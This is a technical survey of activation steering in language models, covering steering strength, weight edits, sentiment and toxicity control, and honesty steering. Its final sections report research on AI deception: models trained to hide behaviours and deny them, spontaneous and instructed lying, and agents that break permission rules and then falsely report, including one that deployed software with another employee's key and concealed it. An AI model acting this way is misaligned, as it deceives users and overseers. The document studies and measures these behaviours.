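A developer can steer every token, only the prompt's tokens, or only the reply's. Steering only the prompt can still influence the reply, because attention carries information from the prompt's altered activations to later tokens. Steering during the reply applies the direction again at each new token, which makes the effect more persistent but also makes any damage more likely to accumulate.

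Steering a single token is sometimes enough to change the whole response. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its response along the refusal direction, at a higher strength than is usual when steering every token. The model refused to answer, and the activations of the later, unsteered tokens also looked like those of a refusal. Refusal may be an unusually easy case, since a reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as one. The effect of steering one token towards a cheerful tone could well fade after a sentence.

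### Relative dose

A strength of 3 means little by itself. If a developer stores the vector as *r*, adding 3*r* takes a strength of 3, but if they store it as 2*r*, the same push takes a strength of 1.5. Activations also differ in length. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Dang and Ngo found that the length grew rapidly in the early layers, stabilised in the middle and rose steeply again near the output. The relative dose takes both differences into account:

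relative dose = length of *αv* ÷ typical length of *h*

In the worked example, the relative dose is 3 ÷ 2.24, or about 1.34. In a real model, a push of length 5 would have a relative dose of 0.5 at a layer where a typical activation has length 10, but only 0.05 at a layer where the typical length is 100. A developer who found a good strength at the first layer and reused it at the second would probably see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the second layer doesn't respond to the vector.

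The ratio matters because transformers usually rescale an activation to a standard length before attention and the feed-forward network use it, so those parts respond mainly to its direction. When the added vector is at right angles to the activation, a relative dose of 0.1 turns the activation by about 6°, a dose of 1 by 45° and a dose of 3 by about 72°, whatever the layer or model. The median is a safer measure of typical length than the mean, because a few tokens can have very large activations. Equal relative doses change the activations of two models by comparable amounts, but the effects may still differ because one model may be more sensitive to a direction than the other.

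### Why only some strengths work

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses how next-token probabilities change as the steering strength *α* increases. It studies a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and is steered with a difference-of-means vector. In that model, steering multiplies the probability of each token *z* by e^(*αM*(*z*)) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *M*(*z*) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the token is in texts with the concept than in texts without it.

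In an invented example with three tokens, the concept is praise and *M* is 2 for "wonderful", 1 for "good" and 0 for "table".

| Strength | "table" | "good" | "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| 5 | under 1% | 11% | 88% |

At a strength of 1, the probabilities have changed, but "table" is still the most likely token, so a program that always picks the most likely token would write the same word as before. Its output changes only at a strength of about 1.4, when "good" becomes more likely than "table". At a strength of 5, "wonderful" has nearly all the probability, and a model that favors the same word this strongly at every position produces repetitive nonsense.

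The probability of "good" rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, even though the word belongs to the target concept. A token gains probability as long as its *M* is above the average *M* of the current distribution. Steering keeps raising that average, which eventually exceeds the *M* of every token except those with the highest *M*. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that nearly all tokens rise and then fall in this way, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens within it. Between these peaks, unrelated words are already losing probability, but the model still has several suitable words to choose from.

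The proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of words and that each context contains only one concept. Real language doesn't meet these assumptions, as the three researchers acknowledge, but they found the predicted patterns in eleven language models, from a small GPT to modern ones. The peaks fall at different strengths in different contexts, so a strength that works on average can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another, even before a developer limits how much capability the model may lose.

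In a full transformer, normalisation is another reason for the upper limit on *α*. As *α* grows, the direction of *h* + *αv* gets closer to that of *v*. After rescaling, the next layer receives almost the same input whatever *h* was, so little information about the user's question remains.

### One vector for four tasks

In November 2026, Hewitt trained a single direction to steer a model towards four different tasks, with only one task at each of four strengths. This is a counterexample to the account above, in which a stronger push produces more of the same concept until the text breaks. The training objective rewarded performing the task and penalised departures from the unsteered model's behaviour. One task was to write with negative sentiment, as judged by another language model. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in earlier work but switched because ordinary replies already tend to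 be slightly positive.

If a vector's length represented a concept's intensity, the four strengths would have produced four degrees of one behaviour. In Hewitt's other result, the sum of two vectors steered towards an unrelated third task, which conflicts with the idea that adding vectors combines their concepts. A developer who added such vectors to get both behaviours would get neither. Less contrived vectors can also be difficult to combine, and Hewitt cites two earlier studies that struggled to steer several concepts at once and proposed techniques to improve it.

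One objection to learned vectors is that they are unnatural, meaning they might exploit quirks of the network, just as an optimised string of gibberish can fool a classifier without showing how it handles ordinary sentences. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are no more natural. The same reply applies to directions from a sparse autoencoder. Hewitt argues that anyone who considers the distinction decisive should define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

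Hewitt cites a 2026 essay by Africa for the opposite view. The essay offers intuitions for why difference-of-means vectors should work and, in part, for why they are natural. In support of this view, nobody optimises an averaged vector for its effect, so it has little opportunity to encode four unrelated tasks at four lengths. Hewitt finds some merit in Africa's intuition but replies that averaged vectors don't work especially well by comparison and don't necessarily lead to natural interventions. But steering better doesn't make a vector more natural, since a search for whatever produces an output should be expected to beat an average that involved no such search.

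In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether ordinary steering vectors represent concepts, using 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. If a vector represents a concept, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into features that include the one for that concept. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. This is evidence against steering vectors being clean copies of a model's concepts, but the result may also be due to the autoencoder, whose features don't necessarily match the concepts the model uses.

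Hewitt advises expecting a network to respond to any intervention in complicated ways and relying on strong evaluations. For example, two vectors need to be tested together even if each has passed its own test.

### Activation basins and adaptive strength

An October 2026 experiment by Finlayson and colleagues may explain why a change in strength can have abrupt effects. They took an activation from ordinary text, rotated it in steps through a full circle without changing its length, and passed the result of each step through several layers. At some angles the output barely changed from one step to the next, and at others it changed quickly. They call the regions of slow change basins, because the layers squeeze nearby activations together there.

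Two activations from real text usually had a fast region between them, which the researchers interpret as a barrier. Artificial activations with similar statistics tended to share one basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996 in the three models tested, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Artificial activations behaved more like real ones as they passed through further layers. The researchers conclude that the layers correct errors by drawing unusual activations back towards regions that produce coherent text.

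If this is right, a weak push has no effect because later layers undo it, and a stronger push works when it moves the activation over a barrier into another basin. An even stronger push can overshoot. This might also explain Hewitt's vector, since increasing the push along one line could move the activation through several regions with different effects, but neither study tested this.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, because a single token is often enough to tell the two apart. The steering vector was the average layer 16 activation on Chinese Wikipedia pages minus the average on English ones. For each token, their adaptive method measures the basins along the steering direction and sets the strength so that the activation lands at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. If that basin lies in the opposite direction, the activation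 is usually Chinese already and the method leaves it unchanged, so this is a form of conditional steering. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese, and how often it clearly belonged to another script, on 10,000 tokens from each source. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either.

| How the strength was chosen | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other | Web text: Chinese | Web text: other |
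|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original length of the vector | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One strength, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive, per token | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible, per token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement came from tuning a single strength. The adaptive method added 1 percentage point on Wikipedia and 3 points on web text, a kind of text the single strength wasn't tuned for. The last row shows that better strengths were available on both sources, but it comes from trying strengths separately on every test token, which no real system could do. The experiment measured only the script of the next token, so we don't know whether the adaptive method writes better Chinese. The adaptive method also passes many points through several layers for each token, while a fixed addition takes almost no computation.

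### Weight edits that amount to steering

Some changes to a model's weights have the same effect as steering. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra had edited 0.016% of Qwen3.5-0.8B's weights, without using gradients, and raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. They presented this as evidence that language models can natively read and write the weights of neural networks.

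Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, worked through the edit. Qwen's loops were so frequent that 93% of its answers on MATH-500 hit the length limit while it was still reasoning. Astra used four pairs of its synthetic texts and normalised their difference of means to get a loop direction *u*. It then changed the output vectors of neurons in the feed-forward networks of layers 15 and 19. Each neuron *i* adds *aᵢwᵢ* to the residual stream, and the edit replaced *wᵢ* with

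*wᵢ* − *α* (*u* · *wᵢ*) *u*

When the model runs, the edited layer therefore adds its usual output plus

−*α* (*a*₁ (*u* · *w*₁) + *a*₂ (*u* · *w*₂) + …) *u*

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the edit pushes the residual stream along the fixed direction *u*, with a strength that depends linearly on how active the edited neurons are. This is the smoothly varying steering described above. If every neuron is edited and *α* = 1, the edit is directional ablation of the layer's output. With *α* = 6, a neuron that used to add 1 unit along *u* adds −5 instead.

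Astra's trials on practice problems resemble an ordinary search for a steering strength. Accuracy was about 9% before the edit, 33% at *α* = 1, 43% at 2 and 48% at 3, while a random direction reached 12.5%. The final version edited 64 neurons in each layer at *α* = 6 and reached 55%. Each trial used a fresh batch of problems, so the smaller differences may be noise. Astra found the direction in 15 minutes and spent about eight hours choosing the neurons and the strength.

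Barry replaced most of that search with a linear program, a standard method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints. The program computed a small edit that pushed looping tokens away from *u* by at least a set amount and barely moved productive ones. With eight neurons per layer, the edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. A direction computed from Qwen's own outputs scored 47.8%, so Astra's synthetic texts helped only modestly in Barry's setup.

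ZhiW and three colleagues at UC San Diego reached the same conclusion about the edit and called it a special case of context-dependent activation steering. They improved on it by training the part that determines how strongly to push, while keeping the direction fixed. The edit removed an obstacle rather than teaching the model mathematics. Astra's attempt to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, achieved no meaningful gain.

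The equivalence between changing weights and shifting activations holds more widely. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, changing the matrix by Δ*W* adds Δ*W* *x* to the output, which is a shift in activations that depends on the input. Across several nonlinear layers, the match is only approximate. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) establishes it to first order, meaning for small changes, and derives conditions under which steering can replicate fine-tuning. *Steer2Edit* converts a steering vector into small weight edits spread over selected attention heads and neurons. The edited model needs no extra code while it runs, but a developer cannot switch the steering off for a single request without restoring the original weights.

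Other weight edits can't easily be reproduced with a steering vector. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes a model twice, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, and adds the difference between the two sets of weight changes to the original model. In its tests, which included reducing sycophancy, this method often generalized to unfamiliar situations better than activation steering, but it requires two training runs.

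## Steering sentiment, toxicity and style

Sentiment, toxicity and style are the easiest behaviours to steer because they show in word choice. A steering vector changes the probability of each next token, and a film review becomes positive if the model picks "charming" over "tedious" often enough. The model doesn't need new knowledge to do this, and many different reviews would count as a success.

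A small push on each word can also add up to a large change in the whole text. Suppose a review has ten places where the model picks either a positive or a negative word, each with a probability of 50%. Positive words will be in the majority in 38% of reviews. If steering doubles the odds of a positive word at each place, its probability rises to 67%, and positive words will be in the majority in 79% of reviews. This assumes the ten choices are independent, but in a real model each word influences the later ones, so a review that opens with praise will probably continue with it.

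### The wedding vector

Turner and colleagues first tested ActAdd on a topic, which is easier to detect from word choice than sentiment is. They added the wedding vector to GPT-2-XL, let the model continue a sentence about meeting a friend for 40 tokens, and checked for nine words such as "bride" and "honeymoon". Steering already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and became less effective at later layers. At layer 6, more than 90% of the continuations contained at least one of the nine words, compared with about 2% without steering. The test did not check whether the model wrote sensibly about weddings.

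The researchers also measured how well the steered model predicted existing web text. Its perplexity fell by 12.5% on wedding-related sentences and barely changed on others. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered perplexity by a similar amount on the wedding-related sentences but raised it by 13% on the others, so the vector does more than insert a word. Steering made "Bride" about five times as likely on average. The tokens that lost the most probability, such as "Image", became around 30% less likely and had no common theme.

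The team tested general knowledge with 29,774 sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts. The model had to supply the last word of each sentence, such as "water" for what a salad spinner is used to remove. Steering barely changed how often the right word was among the model's top predictions. But the team ran this test only with the wedding vector on GPT-2-XL, so it doesn't show that the toxicity and sentiment vectors, which were used on larger models, also left general knowledge intact.

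### ActAdd on toxicity and sentiment

Turner and colleagues used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to steer both toxicity and sentiment. They tested it on two Meta models, the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT from 2022 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 2024.

The toxicity test used 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead models to write insults, threats or slurs. The Perspective API, an automatic service, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. Steering lowered OPT's average score by 16%, from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised its perplexity from 8.9 to 13.8. Llama 3's score fell only 5%, from 0.114 to 0.108, and its perplexity rose from 6.3 to 6.7. Llama 3 may have benefited less because its unsteered score was already close to that of the steered OPT. The small rise in perplexity suggests that the vector may also have disturbed Llama 3 less,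 which could be another reason.

In the sentiment test, the model had to continue an IMDb film review with the opposite sentiment. A classifier called SiEBERT determined whether it had succeeded.

| Model and task | Success, unsteered | Success, steered | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 8.95 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3, positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |
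| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.38 | 20.95 |
| Llama 3, negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.09 | 15.2 |

Both models often turned a negative review positive without steering, so the improvement from steering matters more than the final success rate. On the newer model, this improvement halved for turning reviews negative, from 26 to 13 percentage points, but doubled for turning them positive, from 12 to 25. The benefit of steering also shrank on toxicity. Llama 3's best result came with much higher perplexity, 15.2 compared with 6.09, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability per token from 16% to 7%.

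The paper calls the negative-to-positive result state of the art, but this depends on Llama 3. On OPT, an older method that contrasts the model's predictions under two prompts reached 62.4%, but with a perplexity of 67.1. Turner and colleagues took the competing methods' scores from other papers, which had used different sampling settings and, in at least one case, a different model to measure perplexity. The comparison between steered and unsteered models is therefore more reliable.

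Some ActAdd vectors failed. Subtracting the activations for a space, instead of those for "Hate", from the activations for "Love" gave a vector that left GPT-2-XL as hostile as before. A vector for anger made GPT-2-XL abusive, but the same contrast pair, layer and strength led Llama-1-13B to call the user "a very lucky person". In GPT-2-XL, the anger vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. The text probably stayed coherent despite the vector's length because ActAdd changes only the first few positions of the prompt.

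### What the scores can miss

A sentiment classifier scores tone but not coherence. With the love vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration that the other person was beautiful. A classifier would count this as a success even though it contradicts the start of the sentence. An average toxicity score can fall because many mild continuations became slightly milder, even if the few worst ones didn't change.

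The toxicity and sentiment tests used a version of GPT-3 to measure perplexity. This measure can overrate text that repeats one phrase, because repetition is easy to predict. It can also underrate well-written praise that follows a hostile opening, because the change in sentiment is surprising. Some of the extra perplexity in the sentiment test is therefore unavoidable, but the scores don't show how much.

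The third measure, relevance, compares numerical summaries of the prompt and the continuation, so a continuation that copied the prompt would score very well. When steering turned Llama 3's reviews positive, relevance fell from 0.426 to 0.275. The reviews may have strayed from the film, or the score may have dropped because the opinion changed, as intended.

### Style vectors and human readers

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, extended the approach from single pairs of prompts to whole collections of text. A style vector is the average activation on texts in the target style minus the average over several other styles:

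*v* = *μ*(target) − (1/*s*) [*μ*(style 1) + … + *μ*(style *s*)]

This is a difference of means that weights each of the *s* other styles equally, however many examples each has. A developer doesn't need to know what style the model would otherwise write in.

Four of the same researchers later tested the method with human raters in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026). The team computed vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments and added them at every layer of an instruction-tuned variant of Llama 3 8B. The model answered 19 prompts at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35, and 190 people rated the emotions in its answers from 0 to 7.

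| Target emotion | Average rating, unsteered | Average rating at strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Five of the six emotions became clearly stronger, but surprise did not. Joy started highest, which fits Hewitt's remark that ordinary replies already lean positive. It peaked at 4.63 and fell at the highest steering strength. The dataset had 5,839 comments for surprise and only 814 for fear, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain why surprise failed. Perhaps surprise depends more on what happens in a text than on its vocabulary, but the study didn't test this.

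Readers found the answers about as easy to understand as before up to a steering strength of roughly 0.15. Above that, clarity declined, most steeply for disgust and surprise. The useful range is therefore narrower than it looks in the table, because the disgust and fear ratings at 0.35 are for noticeably worse text.

The team also scored the answers with an automatic emotion classifier, and its scores mostly rose and fell with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.97 or higher for disgust, fear and sadness, but only 0.16 for surprise. At the highest steering strength, the classifier overestimated some effects, scoring disgust, fear and joy near its maximum, while the average human rating never reached 5 out of 7. Steering towards anger raised the classifier's anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2, although the raters clearly noticed the anger. The raters also saw more disgust and sadness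 in those answers, and the classifier underestimated this spillover.

The researchers chose this "uncensored" variant because it responded better to style vectors than standard Llama 3 did in early trials, so ordinary instruction-tuned models may be harder to steer. They tested only single replies, not conversations.

Some features of style are hard to steer even though they are easy to see. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including several formatting habits. Steering worked well for double spacing, but for capital letters it often gave worse results than asking for them in a prompt. A text in capitals has to follow the rule at every word, whereas a positive review can contain a few neutral words. Capitals also force the model to use rarer tokens throughout.

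### Reducing toxicity with less damage

ActAdd is now a baseline that newer methods beat. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the feedback controller of Nguyen and colleagues reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts more than ActAdd, CAA and inference-time intervention. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) replaces the single shift with a separate shift for each cluster of activations. It reports toxicity reductions of up to 43% on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, with no loss of general language ability compared with the unsteered models.

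Conditional steering can also reduce the damage, since many tokens in a reply are already harmless and don't need steering. *GAPS* (2026) compared constant steering with conditional methods that adjust steering token by token. On Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B, the conditional methods produced text with lower perplexity at the same level of toxicity.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, set a fixed limit on the share of tokens each method could steer. One of their methods projects each activation onto the steering direction and steers the tokens furthest from the target. Another also keeps a running average of recent projections, so it steers more often when a whole passage drifts away from the target than when a single word does. On Gemma 2 2B, they measured how steering against toxicity affected the perplexity of ordinary answers. Perplexity was 23.0 without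 steering, 41.2 when they steered every token, 30.2 when they steered a random half, and 23.9 when they used the running-average method to choose the half.

Steering half of the tokens also kept most of the benefit. For fear and sadness, the running-average method achieved 89–92% of the shift from steering every token. The shift was measured by a classifier, and classifiers of this kind disagreed with human readers in the study by Diallo and colleagues. Both models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions.

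### Longer texts and exact intensities

A 40-token continuation, about two sentences, is too short to show whether the effect fades or the damage accumulates. The best evidence on this comes from concepts other than sentiment. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model away from expressing doubt by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer. This removed 99–100% of the detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, and the text became less repetitive as it went on. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

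Sustained steering also changes stories, though it does more damage. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering with a vector for social events raised the share of such events in 100 stories by 17 percentage points, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 24. Doubling the strength increased these changes to 26 and 33 points. But with the stronger positive steering, 8 of the 100 stories had disruptive repetition and 7 contained no recognisable events. The vector also changed how often other kinds of event occurred.

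Keeping a whole text cheerful is much easier than giving one sentence a particular degree of cheerfulness. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) removed a random sentence from a short story or customer review and asked for a replacement with a specified sentiment between −1 and 1. They steered small instruction-tuned models with a sentiment vector built as in CAA. On the stories, the correlation between requested and actual sentiment was 0.08 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.18 for Gemma 2 2B, where 1 would be perfect control. The new sentences were in the right category (positive, neutral or negative) 32% and 39% of the time, respectively, about what guessing would achieve.

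The failure was partly due to the models, since prompting them also gave weak control, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.15. Much larger models followed the same kind of request well when prompted, but the researchers didn't steer them. The scorer, VADER, relies mainly on a list of positive and negative words and misses implied sentiment. Still, the result fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' finding that the same steering strength has different effects in different contexts, so a developer can't treat the strength as a scale of sentiment.

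Most of these experiments used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable commercial model. These representations are at least candidate directions for steering such models.

### Languages other than English

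Nearly all of this work measures sentiment in English. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that in a model trained mostly on English, an English sentiment vector may be at right angles to the sentiment directions for Javanese or Hausa. Adding it would have little effect on tone in those languages. The paper proposes building vectors from multilingual lists of positive and negative words, which are easier to obtain than labelled sentences.

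Formality seems to transfer better across languages. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steered formality in nine languages, including Amharic and Georgian, which the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. About 90% of the texts stayed in the intended language. Most of the others switched to English, more often when the vector pushed towards informality, so the informality vector may also partly encode English.

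## Steering towards honesty

A reader can usually tell from a review's wording whether it is positive, but can't tell from a reply's wording whether it is honest. A truthful statement is correct, while an honest one matches what the model represents as true. If a model has picked up the misconception that people use only 10% of their brains, repeating it is honest but not truthful.

### How honesty and truthfulness come apart

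Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and represents the correct answer to only 40 of them. Its prompt pushes it to deceive, so on half of the questions it gives the opposite of what it represents. It gets 20 of the 40 right by being honest and 30 of the other 60 right by lying, which makes 50 correct answers. A vector that made the model fully honest would raise its honesty from 50% to 100% but lower its truthfulness from 50% to 40%, because it would get only the original 40 questions right.

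More generally, if the model represents the correct answer to a share *k* of the questions and is honest on a share *h*, whether or not it represents the correct answer, then

truthfulness = *hk* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *k*)

More honesty raises truthfulness only if *k* is above one half. With *k* = 0.8, the same vector would raise it from 50% to 80%.

A vector can also raise a model's truthfulness score without making the model more honest. TruthfulQA, the benchmark that most early work used, counts a reply such as "I have no comment" as truthful because it contains nothing false. A model steered to evade every question would therefore get a perfect truthfulness score.

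### TruthfulQA in 2023

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. To avoid rewarding evasion, Li and colleagues counted only answers that were both truthful and informative. Inference-time intervention raised the share of such answers from 30.5% to 43.5% in LLaMA-7B, and from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. However, LLaMA-7B reached 49.5% without steering when its prompt included a few example questions and answers, and adding steering raised this by only 2 points.

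Zou and colleagues used the multiple-choice version of the benchmark, in which the model must choose the one true answer. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 35.9% unsteered and 42.4% with a fixed honesty vector. It scored 54.0% when they computed a new vector for each question from an honest and a dishonest version of the prompt. This method requires extra runs of the model for each question.

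TruthfulQA scores measure whether a model's answers are true. Because the popular answer to a TruthfulQA question is usually wrong, a vector that only steered a model away from popular answers would also score well. Li and colleagues' probes suggested that LLaMA-7B had more correct information than its answers showed, but the benchmark can't distinguish a lie from a sincere mistake.

### MASK and three ways to steer

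The MASK benchmark is designed to separate honesty from accuracy. It compares what a model states with and without pressure to lie, and counts a contradiction as dishonest even if the statement made without pressure was false. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used MASK to test an honesty direction on Llama-3.3-70B.

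They took the direction from 50 scenarios in which the model plays someone who has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. For each scenario, they prompted the model once to report truthfully and once to deflect. They then compared fixed addition with two conditional methods, which change only activations whose projection onto the direction is below a boundary between honest and dishonest text. Target projection moves these activations to a set value on the honest side, while mirror projection reflects them across the boundary, so those further below it move further.

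For example, if the boundary is 2 and the target is 6, an activation with a projection of 1 moves to 6 under target projection and to 3 under a plain reflection. Both methods leave an activation with a projection of 3 unchanged.

The table shows the results on MASK and on 112 new scenarios about admitting a mistake. In the new scenarios, the prompt told the model to deflect, and another model scored its honesty from 0 to 100.

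| Method | MASK, honest answers | Admitting a mistake, all tokens steered | Admitting a mistake, only the reply steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 24 | 24 |
| Fixed addition | 77.1% | 75 | 38 |
| Target projection | 81.2% | 77 | 42 |
| Mirror projection | 75.5% | 62 | 42 |

On MASK, target projection removed about 60% of the dishonest answers, while steering in an earlier study removed only 15%. Herbster and colleagues attribute the improvement to better training data and a careful choice of layer. The gains were largest when the model had to state a fact it had learned or one given in the prompt. They were smaller on scenarios less like the training data, such as those about statistics.

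When the team steered only the reply's activations and not the prompt's, most of the improvement disappeared (last column of the table). Steering therefore probably works in large part by weakening the instruction to deflect as the model reads it. This is useful against a malicious prompt, but it may help less when the pressure to deceive doesn't come from an instruction.

Target projection also reduced general performance the most. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the model's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 65.8% with target projection and to 78.9% with mirror projection. In Llama, activations for neutral text often fall below the honesty boundary, so target projection shifts them even though they need no correction. Mirror projection scores about 6 points lower on MASK but seems the better choice for general use.

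### Hidden behaviours and misaligned fine-tuning

The same direction worked on models whose dishonesty came from fine-tuning. AuditBench contains models that researchers trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An investigating agent found the behaviour in 42–44% of cases without steering and in 83–91% when it could question the steered model. The direction came from the original Llama, before fine-tuning, and apparently remained usable afterwards.

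In another test, the team fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Its honesty score on MASK fell to 46.2%. Steering it towards honesty raised the score to 79.4% with target projection and 74.6% with mirror projection, both above the original model's score. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively.

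The team also tested steering in Among Us, a game in which two impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors raised the crew's share of wins from 49% to 95% with target projection and to 80% with mirror projection. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduced the model's capability. Their MMLU result for target projection contradicts this, so some of the rise to 95% may be due to the impostors playing worse, and the 80% is better evidence that steering made them more honest.

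### Spontaneous and instructed deception

Researchers usually build honesty vectors by telling a model to lie, but a model in use may deceive without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two cases in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The instructed prompts told the model to make something up or leave something out. The spontaneous prompts only described a situation in which deceiving the user would be advantageous. Another model scored the replies for deception from 0 to 100, and the table shows the average scores before and after steering away from deception.

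| Kind of deception | Unsteered | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

The instructed directions transferred well to spontaneous deception, which supports the usual way of building honesty vectors. The spontaneous directions were much weaker against instructed lies but slightly better against spontaneous omission.

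Because the model rarely made things up spontaneously, Luikham also separately analyzed the scenarios in which it did. The instructed direction made the reply honest in 28 of these 29 scenarios (96.6%) and the spontaneous direction in 25 (86.2%), a difference that could easily be chance. Random directions made 35% of the replies honest, so about a third of the fabrications were unstable enough that almost any push removed them. A test without a random control would have credited the honesty vector with those changes too.

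Luikham also found that classifiers detected deception well from the tokens of the reply, but the directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt. At that token, a classifier for spontaneous deception got only 53% right, close to guessing. The steering result fits the finding in *Where Steering Signals Come From* that the end of a prompt reflects what the model is about to write.

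Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes it easier to see when deception starts. Merrill and Srivastava (2026, *The Point of No Return*) stopped such models after different sentences of their reasoning and sampled 50 continuations from each point. In many cases, a single sentence sharply raised the share of deceptive continuations, on average about 60% of the way through the reasoning. They then steered a 7-billion-parameter model with a direction derived from a bluffing card game, starting just before such a sentence and continuing for 50 tokens. Deception fell in all five of their settings, which included used-car sales and job negotiations, but only from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They regard this as a lower bound on the effect, because the model could return to the deceptive plan once the steering stopped. They tested only ten starting points per setting.

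### False reports by agents

An agent that acts through software tools can be dishonest about what it has done. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) introduces tasks in which one detail determines whether an action is allowed. In one episode, an agent deployed software with another employee's key. It then asked for permission as if the deployment had not happened, was refused, and told the user that the deployment could not be completed.

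The team froze such episodes just before the final report and had the agent write it again with and without an honesty direction. They built the direction from honest and false reports that started from the same point, so that differences between tasks would cancel out. They tested it on one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, in 110 new episodes. False reports fell from 71% without steering to 44% with it. In a stricter comparison, 67% of reports were false with a random direction of the same strength and 45% with the honesty direction. A second test on 196 new episodes gave a similar drop, from 77% to 52%.

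In the second test, steering lengthened the reports from an average of 412 tokens to 766, and the steered reports failed a quality check that the researchers had set in advance. The share of reports that fully disclosed the violation rose only from 11% to 24%, so omissions or missing reports probably replaced some of the lies. Steering only the agent's reasoning worked about as well as steering both the reasoning and the report, but steering only the report made it repetitive.

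Fayyazi and colleagues also trained classifiers that predicted a false report before the agent wrote it. Steering against such a classifier's direction did not reduce lying. The rate went from 79% to 81% at moderate strengths and from 73% to 84% at the highest strength. As in Luikham's experiment, a signal could reveal deception without controlling it. The classifier's direction was almost exactly at right angles to the honesty direction.

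The honesty direction also failed when episodes continued after a violation instead of being frozen. In these longer episodes, agents rarely asked for permission afterwards and lied in other ways. False reports rose from 48% to 60% in a first test. In the preregistered test, they went from 29% to 34% of violations, a change small enough to be noise. The direction seems to represent one kind of false report rather than honesty in general.

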